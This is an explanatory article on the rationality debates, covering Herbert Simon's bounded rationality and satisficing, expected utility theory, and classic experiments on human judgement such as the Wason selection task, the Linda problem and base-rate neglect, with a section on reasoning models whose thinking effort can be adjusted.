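# Bounded rationality, dual-process theory and the standards for AI reasoning

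## What were the rationality debates about?

The rationality debates were an argument among psychologists, philosophers and economists over how well people reason and what standard their reasoning should be judged by. They began in earnest in the 1970s, when experimenters started to report systematic mistakes in ordinary people's judgements, and ran into the early 2000s. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, records their nickname, "the Rationality Wars". Much of the debate was about small puzzles.

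One such puzzle comes from Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are yes, no, and "cannot be determined". The psychologist Keith Stanovich presented the puzzle to general readers in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* in 2009, and reported that more than 80 per cent of people choose "cannot be determined". His answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

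Stanovich thinks people reason badly here because they are "cognitive misers", who fall back on whatever kind of thinking takes the least effort. Most people can work through both cases when told to, or when the list of choices leaves out "cannot be determined", but few do it unprompted, and a high IQ helps only slightly.

The opposite reaction is that the test is unfair. *Considering All the Possibilities* (2009), a blog post from the same month, defends the majority on the grounds that the "right" answer rests on an unstated assumption. Nothing in the puzzle rules out that Anne is a horse or a baby, to whom the words "married" and "unmarried" hardly apply. In the post's parallel example, territory A has a democratic government, territory C has an undemocratic one, and B borders both. It doesn't follow that a democratic country borders an undemocratic one, because B could be an ocean.

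In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, about four people in five answer "cannot be determined". The expected answer is "yes", because it holds whether or not Anne is married. The majority would be right if Anne might not be a person, but it is hard to believe that four people in five had this in mind. Still, counting answers can't distinguish people who noticed this possibility from people who read carelessly. To call the majority irrational, a critic has to explain what people were doing when they answered and justify holding them to one standard rather than another. Researchers disputed both for thirty years.

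### Describing, judging and advising

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes three kinds of theory about reasoning. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the judgements people actually make. A normative theory supplies a norm, which is a rule or criterion for judging reasoning good or bad. A prescriptive theory advises a particular reasoner, based on a norm and the reasoner's limits.

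The encyclopedia uses arithmetic as an illustration. A psychologist who studies how children add, or how animals tell larger groups from smaller ones, is doing descriptive work. The norm for arithmetic is Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers through the step from each number to the next and the principle of induction. Prescriptive advice goes into a school curriculum. A course for seven-year-olds will look quite different from a course for adults because their capacities differ, but the same norm applies to both. Teaching the axioms would not be a sensible way to improve either class's sums.

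The three are distinct, but they depend on one another. Suppose a child looks at a 2 and a 3 and writes 23. A psychologist who calls this a mistake in addition must already assume that the child was trying to add, and so that the norms of arithmetic apply. If the child was copying the digits side by side, there was no mistake. The horse objection to the Anne puzzle has the same form. Even in mathematics, the choice of norm is not automatic, since logicians also study weaker systems of arithmetic that do without induction.

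In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) add a further task, which they call the evaluative project, of determining how far human reasoning meets the appropriate norm. Most of the controversy was about this project. A verdict on human rationality depends on both a description of how people reason and a norm for how they should reason, so anyone who dislikes the verdict can dispute either.

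### The Standard Picture

Most experimenters assumed, often without saying so, a norm that the philosopher Edward Stein named the Standard Picture in 1996. On this view, people reason well when they follow principles derived from logic, probability theory and rational choice theory.

One standard of rationality, consistency, comes from logic. A person should not believe both a claim and its denial, and someone who believes that birds sing and bees waggle should also believe that birds sing.

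Probability theory extends the idea to beliefs that come in degrees. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) describes a simple version, Bayesianism, in which a person's confidence in each claim is a number between 0 and 1, and those numbers must obey the laws of probability. In the paper's example, someone is 0.4 confident that the Washington Nationals will win the World Series, and 0.2 confident that they will win it and that their pitcher Stephen Strasburg will also win the Cy Young Award. That person is then committed, even if they have never thought about it, to a confidence of 0.2 divided by 0.4, or one half, that Strasburg will win the award if the Nationals win the Series. Bayesians also have a rule for learning. If the person finds out for certain that the Nationals have won, their confidence that Strasburg will win the award should become one half.

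For choices, the norm is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results:

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here P is the option, the x's are its possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u is the person's utility function. If utility equals the number of euros won or lost, a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to zero, so a person who wants money should prefer the first bet.

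The usual argument for maximising this particular sum is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences. The ordering axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that anyone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice. Under the independence axiom, a person who likes a trip to Rome at least as much as a trip to Oslo must also like a coin toss between Rome and staying at home at least as much as a coin toss between Oslo and staying at home, because staying at home is common to both. A more technical axiom, continuity, excludes options that are infinitely better than others. If someone's preferences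 meet all these conditions, there is a utility function on which that person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

The theorem is about the pattern of a person's preferences, however the person arrives at them. People don't have to calculate expected utilities for it to apply. That made expected utility attractive to economists, who could study choices without studying how people made them. Much of Herbert Simon's objection was to this neglect of the decision process.

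The axioms have critics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, since a person may reasonably be unable to compare two very different careers. Transitivity is easier to defend than completeness. It is also easier to misapply, because it only governs preferences held at the same time. A diner who prefers fish to lamb in March and lamb to fish in May has not violated any axiom, and the encyclopedia notes that experiments on supposedly intransitive people have often confused changes in preference with intransitivity.

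The phrase "principles that derive from logic and probability" is also imprecise, because it leaves open which of the two governs ordinary belief. In logic, someone who accepts ten claims one by one must accept all ten together, but under the laws of probability, someone who is 0.9 confident in each of ten unrelated claims should be only about 0.35 confident that all ten are true. Stein uses logic in his example of splitting a joint belief into its parts and probability in his example of combining beliefs, and the encyclopedia objects that nothing in the Standard Picture explains the switch.

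### Belief and action, rules and results

Philosophers distinguish theoretical (or epistemic) rationality, which concerns what to believe, from practical rationality, which concerns what to do. Rysiew points out that the distinction is less clear than it looks, because we can also assess a belief by its practical effects. A climber who overrates her chances of reaching the top may climb better for it, so a badly founded belief can still serve her goals. Rysiew therefore defines epistemic rationality by its aim, as the effective pursuit of true belief, regardless of a belief's other benefits. Logic and probability belong mainly to epistemic rationality, and expected utility to practical rationality.

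A deeper disagreement concerns what makes reasoning good. Sosis and Bishop divide theories of rationality into rule-based and consequentialist ones. On a rule-based theory, such as the Standard Picture, reasoning is good if it follows certain rules. On a consequentialist theory, it is good if it tends to have good results. Consequentialists differ over which results count, with reliabilists looking for mostly true beliefs and pragmatists for mostly useful ones.

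People can follow the rules of logic and probability and still have false beliefs. A man who is certain that he is Napoleon, and who adjusts all his other beliefs to fit, may be perfectly coherent. Sosis and Bishop think it can also be reasonable to hold inconsistent beliefs. Nineteenth-century physicists trusted Newton's laws and their own observations of Mercury, and they also believed that no unseen object was disturbing the planet's orbit. They knew that these beliefs could not all be true, but Sosis and Bishop think it was reasonable to keep them all because each had excellent support. A strict Bayesian would have to disagree. The rules can still be useful to a reliabilist, who can treat a broken rule of probability as evidence that a way of thinking will lead to false beliefs, while denying that breaking the rule is what makes the thinking bad.

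Judging reasoning by its results is also difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fewer than 3 per cent of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a program that labels every transaction honest will be right more than 97 per cent of the time while detecting no fraud. Anyone judging by results therefore has to decide which errors matter. The acceptable rate of success also varies. In Sosis and Bishop's examples, a gold prospector who is right 30 per cent of the time is doing very well, while a forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time about the free throws of Larry Bird, a basketball player who made 90 per cent of them, is doing terribly. Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout try to combine such considerations in a single standard, Strategic Reliabilism, which holds that a way of reasoning is rational to the extent that it is reliable across many environments, suits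 the reasoner's resources and deals with questions that matter to the reasoner. They largely leave open when a small gain in reliability is worth a lot of extra effort.

The problem is worse for pragmatists. The philosopher Stephen Stich holds that one way of thinking is better than another if it makes us more likely to get what we value for its own sake. But it is usually harder to check whether a belief will help us do that than whether it is true. For example, a student's belief about which summer course will be more fun may determine whether she ends up as a happy doctor or a miserable lawyer, and nobody can foresee that.

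### The parties, 1955 to 2002

Accounts of the debates usually start with Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist. Economists of the time assumed an "economic man" who knew his options, ranked them consistently and could compute the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with an agent who has only the information and computing power of real organisms. Such an agent might satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough.

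In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason published a card puzzle about testing a rule, which most people fail. From the early 1970s two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, developed the heuristics and biases research programme. Their best-known paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), traces many judgements of probability to heuristics, or mental short cuts, that usually work but lead to predictable errors. Kahneman and Tversky counted an answer as an error if it conflicted with an accepted rule of logic or statistics or with an established fact. Because the second test is about results, they were not plain believers in the Standard Picture.

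The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational, because human intuition is the final source of the norms of reasoning. Behavioral and Brain Sciences published his article with commentaries from many of the people he was criticising, including Kahneman, Tversky and Wason. The British psychologist Jonathan Evans also commented. He later became a leading advocate of the theory that people have two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and reflective.

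A decade later the attack came from within psychology. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of the well-known errors do not violate the laws of probability. He later argued that simple heuristics often suit the environments in which people use them. The dispute was sharpest in 1996, when Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accused him of misrepresenting their position and ignoring evidence. Gigerenzer replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that their norms were too narrow and their heuristics too vague to explain anything.

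Around the turn of the century, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West shifted the question from what most people answer to who gets the puzzles right, and whether the same people do well on other tests. In 2000 they also helped spread the labels System 1 and System 2 for fast and slow thinking. Kahneman took up the labels. He received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, as Simon had in 1978.

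### Machines with adjustable thinking time

These debates were about people, but the same questions now arise for language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The number of tokens in those steps, called reasoning tokens, is a rough measure of how long the model thinks. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, the extra tokens help a model plan, compare alternatives and recover from ambiguity.

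The amount of thinking is adjustable. OpenAI offers "reasoning effort" settings that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", with quicker and cheaper answers at the low end and better ones at the high end. Anthropic has a similar control for its Claude models, and its *Steering thinking* describes Claude as deciding, for each request, whether to think and how much. The software company Vercel uses an old laboratory puzzle in its documentation to show programmers how to request high effort. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer too quickly that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

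Simon had to take the limits of the human mind as given, but with a reasoning model, someone chooses the limit, pays for the tokens, and can ask the same question again with a higher limit. Suppose a model answers "cannot be determined" to the puzzle about Anne when its limit is low, and "yes" when its limit is high. The first answer is clearly a mistake by the rules of logic, assuming Anne is a person. The low limit may still have been the right choice if we judge by results, since the question may have been trivial and ten thousand others may have been waiting. If it was the wrong choice, the fault may lie with the model or with whoever chose the limit.

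## Why did Herbert Simon reject perfect rationality as the standard?

Simon traced his doubts about perfect rationality to a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The city's school board and public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads agreed on the programme's purpose, but they argued continually over how much to spend on maintaining the grounds and how much on supervising the children. According to Simon's economics books, the solution was to move money from one use to the other until the last dollar did as much good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that the two managers couldn't do this. Nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use, and the managers had different ideas of what a playground was. One thought of it as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a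 place where children could play together under adult guidance.

### What perfect rationality requires

The "economic man" Simon wanted to replace must know, or be able to compute, the consequences of every option. According to the lecture, he must also be certain how he will value those consequences in the future, and be able to compare them all on one scale, however different they are. In 1955 Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people could or did perform these computations in any situation of much complexity. He admitted that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to assume so.

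Simon's favourite example was chess, where the only difficulty is computation. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, and nothing depends on chance. If both sides play perfectly, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a player could find out which by following every line of play to its end. But *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) puts the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Simon estimated from two middle-game positions that there are roughly 10²⁴ ways for the game to continue over the next eight moves by each player. By looking only for moves that led to clearly good positions, he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 of these continuations. Computers now play much better than any human, but they too examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Unlike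 chess players, people making most everyday decisions also lack information about what will happen.

Economists' standard defence against this sort of criticism was Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that people needn't really calculate, as long as a theory that assumes they do predicts well enough. In his lecture Simon replied that the theory's successful predictions don't favour it over the alternatives. The best-known prediction is that people generally buy less of something when its price rises. Gary Becker, an economist who favoured the classical theory, had shown in 1962 that many other decision rules, including some very foolish ones, lead to the same result, because a higher price reduces what buyers can afford. Friedman's defence also doesn't help the managers in Milwaukee, who would still need a way to divide their budget even if the economy behaved as if everyone maximised utility.

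### Choosing an option that is good enough

Simon had drafted an alternative by 1953, and he published it two years later. The 1955 model simplifies the classical one in several steps.

Simon's first step was to simplify the pay-offs. In the classical theory the value of an outcome, V(s), can be any number, but Simon let it take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling his house, for example, might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. That threshold is his aspiration level, a term Simon borrowed from psychology.

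Simon gave two reasons why a seller might treat offers of $25,000 and $16,000 alike, even though the seller would prefer the larger one. Offers for a house often arrive one at a time, in which case the seller never gets to choose between the two. Rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may also be a fair approximation when extra money soon stops making much difference.

The agent then searches. It picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, S′, and looks for an action a whose possible outcomes, Sₐ, all belong to that set:

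Sₐ ⊆ S′

For a chess player, S′ might be a group of positions that are clearly won. The player picks a promising move and checks the opponent's replies. If one of them spoils the plan, the player drops the move and tries another. If every reply leads to a won position, the player can stop, because more thinking couldn't improve on a certain win. The player doesn't need probabilities, because any outcome that might follow is acceptable.

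A maximiser has to evaluate every option before choosing, whereas Simon's agent examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one, so its choice can depend on the order. When someone sells a house, buyers determine the order of the offers, and the model predicts which one the seller will accept. For chess, however, Simon admitted that he had no theory of which move a player would consider first.

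An agent with a fixed aspiration level may search forever if the level is too high, and will accept a poor option when much better ones are easy to find if the level is too low. Simon therefore let the level change with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A persistent agent may look for new options before lowering its standards. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the choices he offered, and tried to invent safer ones.

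The model also works for goals that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but not know how much salary a better climate is worth. They can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all. The German economist Reinhard Selten later developed this idea into aspiration adaptation theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selten's agent has several goals it can't combine into a single score, and it raises or lowers the aspiration level for each depending on what is feasible.

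There is good evidence that some people behave like this. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car prices in which virtually all dealers began with a high price, kept it for a fixed time and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at the same dealership could have different prices because one had been there longer. A standard economic model of the market fitted the average price and the spread of prices, but only the simple rule correctly predicted how dealers changed their prices over time. Dealers also adapted the rule to local conditions, cutting prices sooner in densely populated areas with more competition. These findings don't prove that dealers earned as much as they could have.

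### The two blades of the scissors

Simon's 1955 paper was mostly about the limits of the agent. He had promised a sequel about the agent's surroundings, which appeared in 1956. He first used the word "satisficing" in that sequel. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory of bounded rationality.

The 1956 paper describes a simple creature that needs only food. It moves along branching paths with food at a few of the junctions. If it sees food, it takes the shortest path there. Otherwise it wanders. It has no utility function and doesn't estimate probabilities.

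Its chance of survival depends on four numbers. Let p be the proportion of junctions with food, d the number of paths leading on from each junction, v the number of moves ahead that the creature can see, and H the number of moves it can make without eating. Each move brings dᵛ new junctions into view. The creature must see food within H − v moves if it is to get there in time, so its chance of starving before the next meal is roughly

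(1 − p)^[(H − v) × dᵛ]

Suppose only one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each junction, and the creature can see three moves ahead. Each move then reveals 1,000 new junctions. If the creature has 100 moves to see food, its chance of starving is less than one in 10,000. A blind creature that wandered through 100 junctions would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding food.

In Simon's example, p and d describe the environment, while v and H describe the creature. If there were food at only one junction in ten million, the same creature following the same rule would almost certainly starve. In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the actor's computing abilities as the other. We therefore can't judge whether a rule is good without considering the environment in which it is used. This idea later became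 the basis of Gigerenzer's work on fast-and-frugal heuristics. The example proves only that simple rules can be enough, because Simon designed the creature's world and included no rivals, predators or misleading signs of food.

### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

The main objection to Simon is that a satisficer may be a maximiser who has taken the cost of searching into account. Looking for a better offer takes time and money, so it makes sense to stop at some point. The American economist George Stigler made this view of search influential in 1961, using the example of buying a second-hand car. On his account, a rational buyer keeps looking until the expected gain from another look is no greater than its cost.

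A simple case shows how well this can work. A seller receives offers one at a time and pays c to see each one. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier offers were. The seller wants the highest price after subtracting the total cost of looking. The statistician Thomas Ferguson shows in *Applications. Markov Models* that the best policy is to accept the first offer that reaches a fixed threshold.

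To find the threshold, imagine that the seller has an offer of exactly t and is wondering whether to look once more. The next offer will be better with probability 1 − t, and if it is better, it will be better by (1 − t)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two. At the best threshold it equals the cost of a look, as long as c is no more than one half:

(1 − t)²/2 = c, so t = 1 − √(2c)

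If c is 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04, or 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the seller will need to see five offers on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The accepted offer will average 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. A seller who took the first offer would average only 0.48 after costs. The threshold needn't be exact, since a seller who used 0.7 would still average about 0.78, and one who used 0.9 would average 0.75.

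This seller is satisficing, with an aspiration level of 0.8, and is also maximising expected utility, if utility is money. Simon knew about this connection before Stigler's paper appeared. In the appendix to his own 1955 paper, Simon derived the best acceptance price for a house seller, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and searching optimally from then on. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle" of utility maximisation.

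His main reply was that calculating the best threshold requires knowing how likely offers of every size are, now and later, while a seller who has already chosen a threshold only has to compare each offer with it. The calculation also requires knowing the cost of looking, which Simon said an organism generally doesn't know. If a seller believes that offers go up to 1 when nobody will pay more than 0.75, and sets a threshold of 0.8, the seller will keep paying for new looks and never sell. A seller who starts at 0.8 and lowers the threshold after refusing several offers in a row will sell the house without calculating any probabilities.

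The seller could do some research before calculating, but would then have to decide how much research to do, and making that decision properly would also take information and effort. In *Satisficing*, a lecture from the mid-1970s, Radner argued that anyone who tries to optimise the search itself eventually reaches a level at which it is no longer useful to assume that they are optimising.

Radner also pointed out that the match between optimal search and aspiration levels is partly a coincidence. In some fairly simple problems, the best policy has no threshold. Suppose a seller doesn't know whether the market is poor, in which case every buyer will offer 0.3, or good, in which case half will offer 0.6 and half will offer 1. Each look costs 0.02. The seller should accept a first offer of 0.3, because no better offer will come, but refuse a first offer of 0.6, because it shows that the market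 is good and that an offer of 1 will probably come soon. A seller who used a threshold and accepted 0.3 would also have to accept 0.6.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon granted that one can always describe satisficing as optimisation by adding a cost of computation. He thought this missed how the problem had changed, from describing the best solution to finding a workable way to reach a reasonable one. He could have objected more strongly that if the costs can be whatever makes a person's behaviour come out as optimal, we learn nothing about the behaviour by calling it optimal. Stigler's approach is informative only if someone can measure the costs separately from the behaviour.

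Simon conceded in his Nobel lecture that satisficing might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search if aspiration levels adapt to experience. Artinger and colleagues report that people in experiments come close to the best stopping rule when they can learn from experience. They conclude that optimisation is the right benchmark when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, and that satisficing can do better when some of these are unknowable or the best choice is impossible to compute.

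### A new norm or new advice?

Simon's criticism could mean that maximising expected utility is the right norm but people who can't live up to it need different advice, or that it is the wrong norm for creatures with limited minds. The first reading fits his early work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he called maximising expected utility "objective rationality", and that he wrote in 1957 of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". In the 1955 paper, he described human attempts at rationality as a crude approximation to the classical kind. He also distinguished the question of how an organism should behave given its limits from that of how to increase its abilities so that it would look more rational "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". In these passages Simon still accepts the classical ideal, though he also suggested in the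 1955 paper that his own definitions might have normative value.

By 1976 Simon had separated substantive rationality, which means choosing the action that best serves one's goals in the circumstances, from procedural rationality, which means deciding by appropriate deliberation. His example was the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Once the prices and requirements are fixed, there is one substantively rational answer, no matter who is looking for it. Procedural rationality concerns the method of finding that answer, and a method that works well on a computer may be useless to someone working by hand.

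The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, shows why Simon thought the limits of computing mattered for norms as well as for advice. With 20 cities there are already about 60 million billion round trips to compare. He argued that there is no point in prescribing the best route if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing, and that a theory of rationality for such problems should be about efficient ways to find good routes. He was too pessimistic about this problem, since computers have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. But they used much cleverer procedures than listing every route, so the example still supports his view that procedures deserve study.

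Simon counted both finding a satisfactory solution to a realistic version of a problem and finding the best solution to a simplified version as satisficing. He and his colleagues had used the second approach to help factories plan production. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best plan easy to compute and meant that managers needed only average forecasts of sales. Nobody believed the formula was exactly right. It only had to produce a better plan than managers would have made without it.

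Reference works disagree about how radical Simon's position was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* places him among those who change the normative standard, while the Stanford encyclopedia emphasises how much of the old standard he kept. He did change what the norm applies to. By 1976 he was judging procedures as well as choices, and a good procedure no longer had to lead to the best choice. But he still needed a way to judge how good a choice was and how much effort was acceptable. Later theories of the value of computation try to answer the second question.

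Satisficing doesn't provide these measures by itself. If the house seller in the earlier example doesn't want to search and sets her aspiration level at 0.1, she will usually accept the first offer and be left with about 0.53 on average, when she could have had 0.8. She has still satisficed perfectly, because she set a threshold and met it. That is a weakness in a norm for selling houses, although some AI safety researchers have seen merit in machines that stop at "good enough" instead of pursuing a goal to extremes.

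Simon recognised the difficulty in 1955, when he wrote that judging one procedure more rational than another usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. In the seller's case that criterion is the expected price minus the cost of searching, so we still need the classical norm to show that her threshold is too low. When nobody can calculate such a figure, Artinger and colleagues recommend testing rival strategies against each other on new cases. This doesn't require knowing the best possible choice, but someone still has to decide what counts as doing well.

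## What did experiments on human judgement find?

From the 1960s onwards, psychologists tested people's reasoning mostly with problems small enough to solve with a pencil, unlike chess, where nobody can compute the best move. They scored the answers against logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Large majorities still got many of the problems wrong. Later experimenters found that modest changes to a problem could turn most of the wrong answers into right ones.

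### Four cards and a rule

In Peter Wason's selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

The answer is A and 7. In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so only a card with an A and no 3 can break the rule. The A might have a number other than 3 on its back, and the 7 might have an A on its back. Turning over the 3 can't show that the rule is broken, because the rule allows any letter behind it.

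Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and compared the four selections that researchers usually report. In the 104 experiments with abstract rules like this one, 39 per cent of these selections were A and 3, 36 per cent were A alone, and 19 per cent were the correct pair. These figures exclude everyone who chose another combination, so they overstate how well people did. In one experiment, only 20 of the 351 participants, about 6 per cent, chose exactly the right two cards.

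One explanation is that people choose the cards that the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. A blog post, *The Wason selection task* (2012), describes a test of this in which the rule is changed to "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". A and 3 are now the correct cards, and people still tend to choose them, but probably not because their logic has improved.

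Matching is only one of at least 15 theories of the task, a number that Ragni and colleagues call embarrassing. They tried to narrow the list by comparing each experiment with 10,000 simulated ones in which people decided about each card separately. The real selections were more regular than the simulated ones, which counts against any theory that assumes the four decisions are independent.

People do much better when the rule is about what someone is allowed to do. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of four cards stood for a drinker and showed either their drink or their age. About 75 per cent of people correctly checked the beer drinker and the under-age person. In the 80 experiments of this kind that Ragni and colleagues pooled, the correct pair made up 64 per cent of the usual selections. The figure was only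 29 per cent for everyday factual rules, such as how someone travels to a city, so everyday content was not enough by itself.

The task also differs between the two versions. People have to find out whether the rule about letters and numbers is true, but they take the drinking rule as given and look for someone breaking it. The rise from 19 to 64 per cent therefore can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

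The psychologist Leda Cosmides thought that people had evolved a special ability to detect cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. The usual explanation at the time was familiarity, since most people can remember or imagine an under-age drinker. To separate the two explanations, *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) used rules that participants could not have come across before, such as one that only men with tattooed faces may eat cassava root. In one kind of story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that men needed a tattoo to get. In the other, men with and without tattoos lived in different places and perhaps ate whatever grew nearby.

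In one test, Cosmides reversed the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. The logically correct choice is then to check the men with tattoos and the men who aren't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would instead check the men who are eating it and the men without tattoos, and Cosmides predicted that people would do this. She reported that all eight of her critical tests, which also covered a rival theory, supported her own. If she is right, people who succeed with the beer rule may not be using logic.

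Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed the rival theory that people learn a general pattern for permissions from experience. They tested a rule with almost no content, which said that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. With this rule, 61 per cent of participants chose correctly, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that only the permission problem had included a helpful restatement of the rule. She acknowledged that her own experiments could not settle whether the ability is innate or learned.

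### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave people a description of a woman named Linda and asked them to rank eight statements about her by probability. The description said she was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The statements included "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

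Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Yet 89 per cent of students with no training in statistics ranked the longer statement as more probable, as did 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in the subject. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

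They then made what they called "increasingly desperate" attempts to get people to see the point.

| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share who favoured the longer statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
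| Choose one of the two to bet on, to win $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

The rating scale was meant to address the objection that people who see the two statements side by side may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. They have less reason to read it this way when they rate each statement separately, but the results hardly changed.

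Tversky and Kahneman addressed the objection more directly in a study of doctors. They described a patient with a blood clot in the lung to 103 specialists in internal medicine, and asked them to rank symptoms by how likely she was to have them. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such cases, and shortness of breath is typical. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91 per cent ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had taken each single symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

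People also made this mistake when real money was at stake. In another experiment, they could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for money, 65 per cent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, even though the shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does.

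### What a positive test means

In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If someone tests positive, and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease? According to Samuels and Stich (2004), in *Rationality & Psychology*, 45 per cent of the group answered 95 per cent. Only 18 per cent gave an answer close to the correct one, which is 2 per cent.

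The norm is Bayes's rule, which follows from the laws of probability. Write D for having the disease and + for a positive result. Then

P(D | +) = P(+ | D) × P(D) / [P(+ | D) × P(D) + P(+ | not D) × P(not D)]

The top line is the probability of having the disease and testing positive. The bottom line is the probability of testing positive at all, whether ill or healthy. If the test never misses a case, the calculation is

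P(D | +) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.0196

Counting people is easier. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the other 999 also test positive. So only about one in 51 people with a positive result is ill.

The starting figure of one in 1,000 is the base rate, and psychologists call giving it too little weight base-rate neglect. The base rate greatly affects the answer. If one person in ten had the disease, the same test result would mean a 69 per cent chance of being ill.

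The question omits how often the test misses real cases, but this doesn't justify the popular answer, since missed cases would only push the chance below 2 per cent. A more serious problem is that it leaves "false-positive rate" undefined. Someone who thinks a rate of 5 per cent means that 5 per cent of positive results are wrong will answer 95 per cent, which is correct on that reading. The term has a different meaning in medicine, and doctors would be expected to know that, but the answer alone doesn't show whether they ignored the base rate or misunderstood the term.

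Doctors did little better when researchers repeated the quiz decades later. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reported that two of 10 medical students and six of 25 senior doctors answered correctly. The most common answer was again 95 per cent.

### Representativeness, availability and anchoring

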